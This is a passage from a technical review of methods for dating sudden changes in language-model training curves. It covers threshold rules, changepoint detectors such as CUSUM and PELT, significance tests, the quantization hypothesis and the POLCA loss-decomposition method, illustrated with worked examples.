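The same dependence makes dates hard to compare across models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, ranked tasks by when each model acquired them. They measured agreement between the models' rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

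| Rule for dating a task | Mean correlation between models | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of 0.8, held for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 50 percent of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80 percent of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can reach a given share of its own best score early while still performing poorly at the task. For example, a model whose accuracy peaks at 4 percent reaches half of its best score at 2 percent. High agreement doesn't prove that the fixed levels give the right dates. But a share of the best score mixes up when a model learned something with how much it eventually learned, which is a good reason to avoid it when the models differ in ability.

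### A level above the start, held for several checkpoints

To date the start of a rise with a threshold, the level should be only a little above the starting score. He and colleagues use

level = max(0.55, initial accuracy + 0.05)

and require the accuracy to stay at or above it for three successive checkpoints. They apply this to linear probes that test whether the rows of the readout distinguish categories of words, such as nouns for animals. The invented curve starts at 0.50, so both terms are 0.55. The first checkpoint to reach that level is step 20,000, at 0.56, and the next two stay above it. The date is therefore step 20,000, the same as under the second-difference rule.

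The initial accuracy matters because a probe can do better than chance on an untrained network. If a probe starts at 0.62, the level becomes 0.67, so the rule measures only the gain from training.

Requiring three checkpoints in a row prevents a single lucky score from setting the date too early. If the model had scored 0.56 at step 10,000 instead of 0.52, the date would still be step 20,000, whereas without the requirement it would be step 10,000. However, a single unlucky score can delay the date. If the score at step 25,000 had dipped to 0.54, the count would have started again, and the date would be step 30,000.

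The amount of training that three checkpoints span also varies, from 200 steps early in Billa's runs to 4,000 steps after step 50,000. The same rule is therefore much stricter late in training, which could affect comparisons between early and late skills.

### The first correct answer

All of these rules need an average over many questions. Baherwani and colleagues instead date competence on a single prompt, using the first checkpoint at which the model gives the correct next token a higher probability than any other token. This is meaningful evidence of competence because the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. They find the checkpoint by binary search, which assumes that the correct token remains the most probable at every later checkpoint.

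The search starts from the final checkpoint. If the model fails there, Baherwani and colleagues record that it never acquired the capability, even if it succeeded earlier. A temporary success can also make the search return the wrong checkpoint when the model passes at the end. Suppose a model with 8 checkpoints succeeds only at checkpoint 3 and from checkpoint 6 onwards. The search tests checkpoint 4, finds a failure and discards everything before it. It then ends at checkpoint 6, missing the first success at checkpoint 3.

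Models can lose an acquired ability on tasks other than those Baherwani and colleagues checked. In the grokking runs of *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), test accuracy sometimes fell back below 0.95 long after first exceeding it. To get checkpoints from before the transition, the study used only those before the first crossing, because selecting every checkpoint below 0.95 would have included some from long afterwards.

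If the model never gets a prompt wrong after getting it right, the rise in accuracy over any interval equals the share of prompts that switch from wrong to right in that interval. On the invented curve, 12 percent of the prompts would switch between steps 20,000 and 25,000. Among prompts that switch, the median would do so at the step where accuracy reaches 0.65, halfway up the rise.

### Age of acquisition

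Research on children's vocabulary uses a similar midpoint. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of children produce it. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, adapted this to training runs. They measured the surprisal of each of 611 words, −log<sub>2</sub> *P*(word), averaged over up to 512 places where the word occurs. (Surprisal is the loss in bits instead of nats.) They did this at about 200 points in training and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results for each word. The cutoff is

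cutoff = ½ (surprisal of a random guess + lowest surprisal the model reaches)

and the age of acquisition is the step at which the fitted curve crosses it, on a logarithmic scale with base 10.

The midpoint in surprisal corresponds to a very low probability. In a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, a random guess has a surprisal of 15 bits. If the model eventually reduces a word's surprisal to 5 bits (a probability of about 3 percent), the midpoint cutoff is 10 bits (about 0.1 percent). Chang and Bergen would count the word as learned at that point, though the model would rarely predict it. Billa found the same difficulty with the midpoint of log-probability.

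A model can reach such a cutoff without learning when to use the word. If the word makes up one in every 500 tokens of the text, a model that gives it a probability of 1/500 in every context has a surprisal of 9 bits, which is already low enough to meet the cutoff. Chang and Bergen found that models do begin by predicting words according to their overall frequency, and that a word's frequency explains more than 90 percent of the variation in its age of acquisition. The cutoff probably causes some of that relationship, since learning a common word's frequency can be enough to reach it.

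Fitting a curve uses every checkpoint, so one noisy score has less influence, and it can locate the break between two checkpoints. On the invented accuracy curve, the midpoint is 0.65. Straight lines between the checkpoints are enough here, and they cross 0.65 at step 23,750, whereas the first checkpoint above 0.65 is at step 25,000.

The fitted curve must have the right shape, however. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found a single S-curve unreliable for its data and fitted a double one, which can follow an improvement that comes in two stages. It reports both the date at which the curve is 50 percent of the way up and the average date over ten cutoffs from 50 to 95 percent. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026), which tests how well a model predicts words for actions it sees in images, uses the same two measures. On the invented curve, the 95 percent cutoff falls near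 step 34,200, and the average over all ten is about step 27,800. The average depends less on any one cutoff, but it is harder to interpret because it marks neither the midpoint nor the end of the rise.

### A score for how sudden the rise is

A date doesn't show whether the change was sudden. BIG-Bench has a score for this called breakthroughness (*B*), and a companion score called linearity (*L*). *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives formulas for both:

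*B* = *I* / √(median of the squared differences)

*L* = *I* / √(mean of the squared differences)

The differences are the changes in score between consecutive points. *I* is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest comes first. BIG-Bench applies the formulas to models of increasing size, so using them on checkpoints is an adaptation.

The differences in the invented curve are .01, .01, .02, .02, .12, .08, .03, .01, 0 and 0. The square root of the median square is about 0.016, and *I* is 0.30, so *B* is about 19. A straight line from 0.50 to 0.80 has ten equal differences of 0.03 and a *B* of 10. The median makes *B* sensitive to breaks because a few large jumps barely change the median, while a long plateau lowers it. *L* uses the mean, which large jumps raise sharply, so *L* is lower for the invented curve (6.3) than for the straight line (10).

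The second-difference rule always reports a break, even when there is none. Breakthroughness can help identify these cases. The noisy curve from earlier, for which the rule gave step 30,000, has a *B* of only 1.9. But *B* depends heavily on how much of the plateau the checkpoints cover. If the invented run continued at 0.80 for ten more checkpoints, more than half of the differences would be zero, so the median would be zero and *B* would be infinite. Runs must therefore have the same checkpoints for their *B* values to be comparable.

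### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the questions a researcher could have asked, so its score has a sampling error. For *n* independent questions and a true accuracy of *p*, the standard error is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For the 320 agreement prompts of He and colleagues, the standard error at chance is √(0.25/320), or about 0.028. A score of 0.55 is therefore 1.8 standard errors above chance, and a model that guesses would reach it about 4 percent of the time. A score of 0.60 is 3.6 standard errors above chance, and a guessing model would reach it less than once in 4,000 tries. (He and colleagues use their 0.55 rule for the word-category probes, not for this test.)

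A confidence interval can also show that a score is not clearly above chance. He and colleagues report 95 percent Wilson intervals for the model's accuracy on the agreement tests. These intervals stay reasonable even when accuracy is exactly 0 or 1, where the simple formula gives a standard error of zero. For 176 correct answers out of 320, a score of 0.55, the interval runs from 0.495 to 0.604 and so includes chance.

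Under a first-crossing rule, the risk grows with the number of checkpoints because the model can pass at any of them. A model that guesses on a fresh set of 320 questions at each of eleven checkpoints has a more than one-in-three chance of reaching 0.55 at least once. Over Pythia's 154 checkpoints, it would almost certainly do so. Requiring the model to pass at three particular checkpoints in a row would cut the 4 percent risk to less than 1 in 10,000.

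That calculation assumes independent tests, but researchers normally use the same questions at every checkpoint. Suppose the noun nearest to the verb has the same number as the subject in 55 percent of the prompts. A model that always matches the verb to the nearest noun then scores 0.55 at every checkpoint without having learned anything about subjects, and three passes in a row are no more convincing than one. Requiring consecutive passes guards against fluctuations between checkpoints, but not against prompts that happen to favor a shortcut the model uses.

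Questions within one test may not be independent either. If the 320 prompts used only 40 subject nouns, and the model got all eight prompts for a noun either right or wrong together, the test would in effect have 40 independent questions. The standard error would then be 0.079, and a score of 0.55 could easily be due to chance.

Repeating the same questions does help when measuring change. Suppose that between two checkpoints, 20 of the 320 answers change from wrong to right and 4 change from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 0.50 to 0.55. With two separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.039, and the rise would be only 1.3 standard errors. With the same questions, the 296 answers that stayed the same add no noise to the comparison, so the standard error is about 0.015 and the rise is 3.3 standard errors. A researcher who keeps the answers to individual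 questions, and not only the averages, can therefore detect a much smaller change.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule matters most when comparing an internal onset with a behavioural one. Suppose both curves were identical to the invented one. A researcher who dated the internal curve by its sharpest bend and the behavioural curve by an accuracy of 0.70 would get steps 20,000 and 30,000. The internal change would appear to come 10,000 steps earlier, only because the rules differ. Researchers therefore need to date the same part of the rise on both curves. Even then, the comparison is only approximate if the curves use different measures, such as probe accuracy and log-probability.

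It also helps to fix the rule before seeing the curves. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* set its rule for selecting checkpoints before training the runs that would confirm its result. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* chose the step that separates grokking from early generalisation after seeing its results. That seems harmless there, because the step falls in a wide gap between the two groups of runs. On a gradual curve with no such gap, picking the rule afterwards can move the date of the break by thousands of steps.

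| Rule | Result on the invented curve | What it dates | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest second difference, *D* = 5K | 20K | Start | The curve has one clear rise, little noise and checkpoints at most *D* apart |
| max(0.55, initial + 0.05), held for three checkpoints | 20K | Start | The chance level is known and the test is large enough for 0.05 to exceed the noise |
| Halfway between chance and the best score, from a fitted curve | about 23,750 | Midpoint | There is no natural pass mark, or there are many words or skills to compare |
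| Fixed level of 0.60 or 0.70 | 25K or 30K | Competence | Different models take the same test, and the level is well above chance |
| 90 percent of the best score | 30K | Competence relative to the model's own best | The runs are equally long and end at similar scores |
| Correct token ranks first | One date per prompt | Competence on that prompt | Single prompts matter, and the model doesn't lose answers it has found |
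| Breakthroughness | No date; a score of 19 | Nothing; it measures suddenness | Many curves with the same checkpoints need sorting by how sudden they are |

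## Fitting segments and testing a break against chance

Most of the rules so far depend on a few points of the curve, so one noisy checkpoint can change the estimated date of the break. Other methods use every checkpoint, either by fitting straight lines to the curve or by dividing it into segments with different averages. These methods return a date for almost any curve, so a researcher still has to test whether the break could be due to chance.

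### Straight lines joined at knots

A plateau, a rise and a second plateau look roughly like three straight lines joined end to end. The formula is

*f*(*t*) = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*t* + *b*<sub>2</sub> max(0, *t* − *k*<sub>1</sub>) + *b*<sub>3</sub> max(0, *t* − *k*<sub>2</sub>)

The lines meet at the knots, *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>. Each "max" term is zero before its knot and changes the slope after it. The three slopes are therefore *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>, and *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>. A program searches for the values that minimize the sum of squared errors.

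For the invented accuracy curve from the previous section, with *t* in thousands of steps, the best fit is

*f*(*t*) = 0.498 + 0.0026*t* + 0.0174 max(0, *t* − 19.0) − 0.0194 max(0, *t* − 31.2)

The first knot, at about step 19,000, marks the onset. The slope after it is 0.0026 + 0.0174 = 0.02, so accuracy rises by two percentage points per thousand steps until the second knot.

Aoyama and colleagues date induction heads this way and use these first knots in their law for predicting when the heads form. They take the slope of the next segment as the speed of the change. Measuring onset and speed separately helps because training conditions can affect one without the other. When more of the training text contained repeated word pairs, induction heads formed faster but not detectably earlier.

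Aoyama and colleagues chose three segments because their curves showed three phases. A skill that improves in two stages would need more segments. The speed can depend on very little data, as in the invented curve, where only three checkpoints lie on the steep line. Switching to a logarithmic step axis can also move the knots.

### The largest difference between two averages

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, use a version of CUSUM, which is short for cumulative sum. It splits the curve after each checkpoint in turn and compares the averages on the two sides:

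CUSUM<sub>*t*</sub> = | mean of the scores after *t* − mean of the scores up to *t* |

The break is at the split with the largest difference. On the invented curve, that split comes after step 20,000. The first five scores average 0.526 and the last six average 0.772, a difference of 0.246. Splitting one checkpoint later gives a difference of 0.238, so the estimated break could easily be off by one checkpoint.

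Statisticians usually scale this difference. In the version that *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* (2019) describes, it is multiplied by

√( *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>) )

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of scores on the two sides. An average of two scores is much noisier than an average of twenty, and the scaling makes the noise equal at every split. Both versions choose the same split on the invented curve, but they can disagree widely on others.

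### Costs and penalties

CUSUM always finds exactly one break. The Python library ruptures can also estimate the number of breaks. Its accompanying review, *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (Truong, Oudre and Vayatis, 2018), describes each detection method by its cost function, search method and constraint on the number of breaks.

The cost measures how much the scores vary within a segment. The simplest cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average. More breaks always allow a closer fit, so the method adds a penalty β for each one and minimises

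(sum of the segment costs) + β × (number of breaks)

The fitting error for the invented curve is 0.178 with no break, 0.014 with one break after step 20,000, and 0.004 with a second break after step 25,000. Any penalty between about 0.010 and 0.165 therefore gives one break. A larger penalty gives none, and a smaller one gives at least two.

Binary segmentation makes the split that most reduces the objective function, then repeats the search within each part. It never revises an earlier split, and *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) warns that the effects of several breaks can cancel out, as when a score rises and later falls back. PELT, which *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced, finds the exact minimum of the objective function. It works through the series in order and discards candidates that can no longer be the last break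 in the best solution. Researchers rarely have more than a few hundred checkpoints, so speed hardly matters and the exact method is the better choice.

Manna and colleagues used ruptures with a different cost function, rbf. This function compares every pair of scores in a segment and is low when most pairs are close together. It can detect changes in spread as well as in the average, so it might produce a break where a curve only becomes noisier.

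### Early wrong preferences in a small model

Manna and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with Meta's OPT design on 100 million words from BabyLM, a collection of text meant to resemble what children encounter. They tested checkpoints up to step 30,800, about a billion tokens into training, on all 67 BLiMP sets.

For each set, they compared the perplexity of the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means that the model finds the sentence more likely. The curve they analysed is

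gap = log(total perplexity of acceptable sentences) − log(total perplexity of unacceptable sentences)

A negative gap means the model prefers the acceptable sentences overall. Each set was classified by its average gap over the first 30 percent and the last 30 percent of checkpoints.

| Preference | Sets | Average CUSUM date | Average ruptures date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right early and late | 34 | 7,351 | 6,234 |
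| Wrong early, right late | 9 | 20,367 | 6,994 |
| Wrong early and late | 24 | 5,542 | 6,798 |

No set went from right to wrong. (The paper's text gives 33 sets in the first group, but its tables list 34, the number needed for a total of 67.) One of the 24 sets in the last group, on agreement with irregular plurals, had switched to the right preference by the last five checkpoints. On the other 23, about a third of BLiMP, the model adopted the wrong preference early and kept it to the end of the run.

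Manna and colleagues suggest that the model first learns which words tend to follow each other, and gets stuck where those frequencies favour the wrong sentence. One set contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the unacceptable "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A model that uses only adjacent words would therefore assign a higher probability to the second sentence, even though "talk to" has no object there.

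To test this idea, they set aside nine sets with little separation and five with poorly matched sentences. Among the rest, they judged that word-pair frequencies favoured the wrong sentence in 12 of the 14 sets the model got wrong, and the right one in all 30 it got right. The pattern is promising, but they judged most sets by hand. They planned a stricter test using a word-pair model built from the same training text.

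Calling the model "stuck" also seems premature. The learning rate was set to rise for the first 32,000 steps, so it was still rising at the last checkpoint. The model did worse on BLiMP than all five comparison systems, including one that uses only short word sequences. Longer training might have corrected more of the errors.

The total-perplexity measure also calls for caution, because a few very unlikely sentences can dominate it. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs the acceptable sentence has a perplexity of 80 and the unacceptable one 100, but in the tenth the values are 1,000 and 500. The totals are 1,720 for the acceptable sentences and 1,400 for the unacceptable ones, so the set counts as wrong even though the model is right on nine pairs.

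### Why the two detectors disagree

The two detectors often give very different dates for what is essentially the same curve.

| BLiMP set | CUSUM | ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 20,000 | 6,850 |
| Causative | 30,000 | 8,200 |
| Superlative quantifiers 2 | 24,000 | 4,900 |
| Wh-island | 350 | 9,750 |

Across the 67 sets, the median difference is 5,600 steps. In 20 sets the difference is more than 12,000 steps, over a third of the run.

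Manna and colleagues describe the dates from ruptures as more conservative but don't explain the disagreement. The explanation below is based on their formulas and published dates and is not one of their findings.

Their CUSUM formula leaves out the scaling for segment length, so it is noisiest near the ends. With 40 checkpoints and independent noise, the difference between the averages before and after a split is 2.3 times as noisy when the split follows the second checkpoint as when it falls in the middle. Excluding a few checkpoints at each end, as they did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The dates fit this explanation, with 18 at step 350 and another eight at step 28,000 or 30,000. Even methods designed to find breaks near the ends have trouble there. *Break Point Detection for Functional Covariance* (2020) tested a CUSUM weighted for this purpose in simulations, and the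 dates it gave were widely scattered when the true break came a tenth of the way in.

Slow drift causes a second problem. Suppose a score rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 11 checkpoints. The unscaled difference is 5.5 at every possible split, so all splits tie. If noise raises the last score from 10 to 11, the largest difference becomes 6.5, at the last split. Slight curvature has a similar effect. The formula gives a late date to a rise that gradually speeds up and an early date to one that gradually slows down, although neither has a break.

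The scaled version, or a squared-error cost, would instead split a steady drift near the middle of the list of checkpoints. That split is no more meaningful, and its location depends on which checkpoints the researcher saved. *The Ignition Index* (2026) may be an example. It applied PELT to a probe-based measurement at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and found a break at step 256, the tenth checkpoint, after which the measurement averaged 67 percent higher. The break could be real, but a steady drift across those checkpoints would produce a break at the same step.

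All 67 ruptures dates of Manna and colleagues fall on five checkpoints (3,450, 4,900, 6,850, 8,200 and 9,750), although CUSUM dates such as 6,350 and 7,650 show that there were others in between. A likely cause is the "jump" setting in ruptures. *Linearly penalized segmentation (Pelt)*, in the ruptures documentation, explains that a jump of *k* restricts the search to every *k*-th position, which saves time on long series. The documentation's *Pelt* page gives a default jump of 5 and a default minimum segment length of two points. On the 11 checkpoints of the invented curve, these defaults would allow only one split, after step 20,000, whatever the scores were. Anyone using ruptures on checkpoints should set the jump to 1.

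These problems weaken Manna and colleagues' claim that a critical phase of learning culminates around steps 5,000 to 7,000. Only two of the 67 CUSUM dates fall in that range. The average dates for the first and last groups land near it because they combine very early dates with very late ones. In the group that stayed wrong, the median CUSUM date is step 1,250.

Manna and colleagues chose CUSUM as their main method because it separated the three groups more clearly, which makes the separation weaker evidence. The group that goes from wrong to right has significantly later CUSUM dates than the other two. But the sets in that group were defined as having the wrong average preference in the early checkpoints, so their later dates partly follow from the definition.

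The sizes of the attention weights begin to differ between layers around steps 4,000 to 6,000, and this evidence doesn't depend on either detector. Something may well change in that period, but the BLiMP dates don't establish it.

### Comparing the break with a smooth curve

The first check is whether a model with a break fits better than a smooth curve. These are the results for the invented accuracy curve:

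| Fit | Parameters | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 0.0178 |
| One step after 20K | 3 | 0.0136 |
| One S-curve | 4 | 0.0005 |
| Three joined lines | 6 | 0.0003 |

The step fits only slightly better than a straight line, and the three joined lines fit only slightly better than the S-curve. In each pair, the two fits are within one point of each other on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes every extra parameter. The data therefore support a rapid rise in the middle, but not an instant jump or a sharp bend.

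If a segmented fit is clearly better than a straight line, we can rule out steady improvement. It would be evidence of a sharper change if the segments also fit clearly better than an S-curve, but few runs have enough checkpoints during the rise to show that.

### Shuffled and simulated curves

A shuffle test estimates how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. The researcher puts the scores in random order many times, runs the whole detector on each shuffled series, and counts how often the largest difference is at least as big as in the real series. The search has to be rerun each time because the detector selects the split where the difference looks largest, which would make an ordinary *t*-test at that split too lenient.

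For the invented curve, a shuffled series matches the real result only if the five lowest scores all come first or all come last, which happens in 2 of 462 cases (0.4 percent). But a straight line from 0.50 to 0.80 also passes the test, at 0.8 percent, with the scaled version of CUSUM. Shuffling can therefore rule out random fluctuation around a constant level, but not gradual improvement.

Shuffling also removes dependence between neighbouring scores. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, and researchers usually test them on the same questions, so a chance deviation can last for several checkpoints and look like a new level. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) describes a similar problem in climate research, where an apparent acceleration in global warming after 1974 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for correlation between successive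 values. The acceleration would have to be at least 55 percent larger to be detectable.

*Automating Data Monitoring* (2019) simulated series with no break, some of which had a steady slope or correlated noise. Standard rules that assume independent data raised false alarms on almost all of the series, while a method that models slopes and correlated noise did so on about 20 percent.

A better null for a training curve is a smooth curve with realistic noise. The researcher fits an S-curve, simulates many series from it with noise as correlated as the real residuals, and runs the detector on each. If the real break improves the fit more than the breaks found in nearly all the simulated series, gradual change with correlated noise is an unlikely explanation. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) offers another option, a detector that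 allows for drift. Either approach needs enough checkpoints to estimate the correlation, and 11 is too few.

Circular shifts instead test whether several measurements change at the same time. A shift moves every value in a curve by the same number of positions, and values that fall off the end return at the start. Each curve keeps its shape except where the ends join, but loses its alignment with the others. He et al. did this 200 times with six measures of change in the readout. The measures coincided more than chance would predict in three Pythia models, but not clearly in OLMo-2-7B (*p* = 0.12). This test can rule out a chance coincidence in timing, but it doesn't show that any individual change was abrupt.

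Some measurements also need a simulated chance level. Aoyama and colleagues score induction heads by how much attention they place on one particular earlier token. When a model sees only four tokens at a time, a head can place a lot of attention on the right one by chance. They simulated random attention and found that, to be above chance at the 1 percent level, a score had to reach 0.72 with four tokens, 0.35 with eight and 0.16 with 16. None of their models with these short contexts reached the threshold, so they excluded those models from the analysis of onsets. Without this check, the line-fitting method would have given those models onsets too.

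### Other settings and other seeds

A real break should also survive reasonable changes to the detector. A researcher can vary the penalty, the cost function, the number of segments and the number of checkpoints excluded at the ends, or remove every second checkpoint. If the break's date hardly moves, it is unlikely to be a product of one setting. He and colleagues did a version of this check by refitting their analysis of the Pythia readout with different settings and seeds. Of the 21 fits, 20 gave the same window of training, and the other gave the next one.

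Agreement between settings doesn't always mean the break is real, though. Two detectors can both split a steady drift in the middle and so agree on the date of a break that never happened. The comparison with a smooth curve should therefore come first.

None of these checks can show that the break would occur in another training run. That requires retraining the model with new seeds, since refitting the detector reuses the same run. Induction heads did recur across seeds, and the point in training when they formed varied little. Manna and colleagues trained with a single seed. Retraining with other seeds would show whether the same 23 sets go wrong every time, as the word-pair explanation predicts, or whether some went wrong by chance.

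## Finding breaks that the average loss hides

All of these checks start from a curve that a researcher chose to plot, such as a BLiMP score, so they can only find breaks in skills that somebody thought to test. Other methods search the training run for groups of tokens, or periods of training, that change together.

### How sudden drops add up to a smooth curve

In a hypothetical example, each token depends on a single skill. The tokens that depend on skill *k* make up 0.608/*k*² of the text, which is 61 percent for the first skill and 0.6 percent for the tenth. A token's loss is 1 nat until the model learns the skill and 0 from then on. The model learns rarer skills later, reaching skill *k* at step 100*k*².

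| Step | Skills learned | Average loss | Drop from the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 400 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.152 |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.135 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.030 | 0.0015 |
| 160,000 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.0004 |

The first few drops would be obvious on a plot. The twentieth drop lowers the average loss by only 0.0015 nats, even though the loss on the affected tokens goes from 1 to 0 in one step. Late in the run, the average loss looks like it falls smoothly, halving whenever the number of steps quadruples.

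### The quantization hypothesis

This example is a simple case of a theory that Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to explain why the loss falls smoothly as models grow while particular abilities seem to appear abruptly. Their quantization hypothesis is that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, or quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The hypothesis also assumes that how often each quantum is needed to predict text follows a power law.

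Suppose the *k*-th quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from *b* to *a*. A model that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

*L*<sub>*n*</sub> ≈ *a* + *c* · *n*<sup>−α</sup>

where *c* is a constant. To get from quanta to training steps, Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. After *S* steps, the model has learned a number of quanta proportional to *S*<sup>1/(α+1)</sup>, and the part of the loss above *a* is proportional to *S*<sup>−α/(α+1)</sup>. The invented model has α = 1, which gives an exponent of −½ and explains the halving.

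Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits, one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The active control bit selects three task bits, and a small network has to decide whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. Subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the overall loss fell smoothly. The mechanism therefore works when the data has the right structure, but the researchers built that structure into this task.

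Michaud and colleagues found a less clear pattern in real text when they compared the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many. If predicting a polygenic token really depends on several quanta, even the loss curve for that one token can hide the breaks.

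However, those breaks may not exist. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation. They trained only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise, and they compared finished models rather than checkpoints within a run.

They also tried to find the quanta directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to their gradients in the smallest Pythia model. A token's gradient describes how its loss would respond to a small change in each weight, so similar gradients suggest that the model uses the same mechanism for both tokens. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continue a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this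 is a weak test.

The assumption about learning times may be wrong even if quanta exist. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quanta model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps, and a different model that also has discrete skills seems to match published scaling laws better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the original argument to derive a scaling law for models that train repeatedly on limited text.

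### Splitting a token's loss by direction

If one token can draw on several skills, sorting tokens by their loss curves won't separate those skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues presented a method for this problem, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), at ICLR 2026. It splits each token's loss curve into parts that correspond to different directions of movement in weight space.

The first step is to choose the directions. At regular intervals during training, a program finds the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, excluding those it has already collected. (This direction is the top eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.) Training often oscillates along sharply curved directions without making progress, so Kangaslahti and colleagues discard any direction along which the average loss went up over the whole run.

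The second step divides the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints among the directions. For a direction *b*,

contribution of *b* ≈ (slope of the token's loss along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*)

Suppose the weights move 0.03 along one direction, where a token's loss has a slope of −2, and 0.05 along another, where the slope is +1. The contributions are −0.06 and +0.05. The token's loss falls by only 0.01, so its ordinary curve hardly registers either change. (The full formula adds a correction for curvature, which makes little difference in practice.)

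Kangaslahti and colleagues add up a direction's contributions from the start of training and call the resulting curve the projected loss. Each token has one curve per direction. A token's curves need not add up to its total change in loss, because a few dozen directions cover only a tiny part of a space with millions of dimensions.

The third step groups tokens whose projected losses have similar curves. For each direction, the researchers remove tokens whose projected loss rises along it, then group the rest with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, which leaves out tokens that fit no group. Because each direction is clustered separately, one token can belong to several groups. The researchers then look at what the tokens in each group have in common.

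### Carrying in addition

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried POLCA on a task whose skills they knew in advance. They trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers, and followed the 5,000 output digits of 1,250 test problems. The digits differ in position, from thousands to ones, and in whether they need a carry. In 457 + 268, for example, the tens digit is 2 rather than 1 because 7 + 8 carries a 1. They collected one direction every 200 training steps, 50 in all.

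Clustering the ordinary loss curves produced groups that largely matched the digit positions, which the model learns at different times, but did not separate carries. The table gives the share of carry digits in the purest group for each method.

| What the researchers clustered | Share of carries in the purest group | Groups with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each token | 51.4% | 0% |
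| Change in loss between checkpoints | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by POLCA directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

If the digits are random, about 47 percent of tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so using the plain loss was hardly better than picking digits at random. POLCA's purest group contained about 74 percent of the carries, excluding tokens the algorithm marked as outliers.

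This comparison is somewhat biased towards POLCA, because clustering plain losses gives one set of groups, while POLCA gives one set for each direction, and the table reports the best group overall. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings that worked best on this task. But POLCA's second and third purest groups were 94.6 and 90.3 percent carries, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky group.

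The figures for hidden breakthroughs are less convincing. Kangaslahti and colleagues date breaks with the second-difference rule and count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if the group's average date falls after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened. They set no minimum size for the change, so even noise could count as a break. They also print the rule without reversing its sign for a falling loss, so some of the late dates may mark the end of a drop that started before step 1,000.

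### Grammar in Wikipedia text

In the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 test tokens. They started with 30 directions and kept 26.

Nobody knows the right skills for this text, so the researchers labelled the groups by parts of speech. A program tagged each token and the three tokens before it, then looked for one or two tags that covered at least 70 percent of a group at a given position. On 22 of the 26 directions, at least one group had such a label. They then refined the labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest the centre of each group.

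One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Two groups moved in opposite ways along another direction. The first contained appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them), and the second contained similar-looking phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. The projected loss of some of these groups changed abruptly while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. Clustering the ordinary losses found only very early breaks and a simple skill, completing nouns that span several tokens.

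These groups are plausible, but 22 out of 26 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Each direction has several groups and each group has four positions that could match, so some labels would come up by chance. Labelling random sets of tokens in the same way would show how many.

### What the directions and groups leave open

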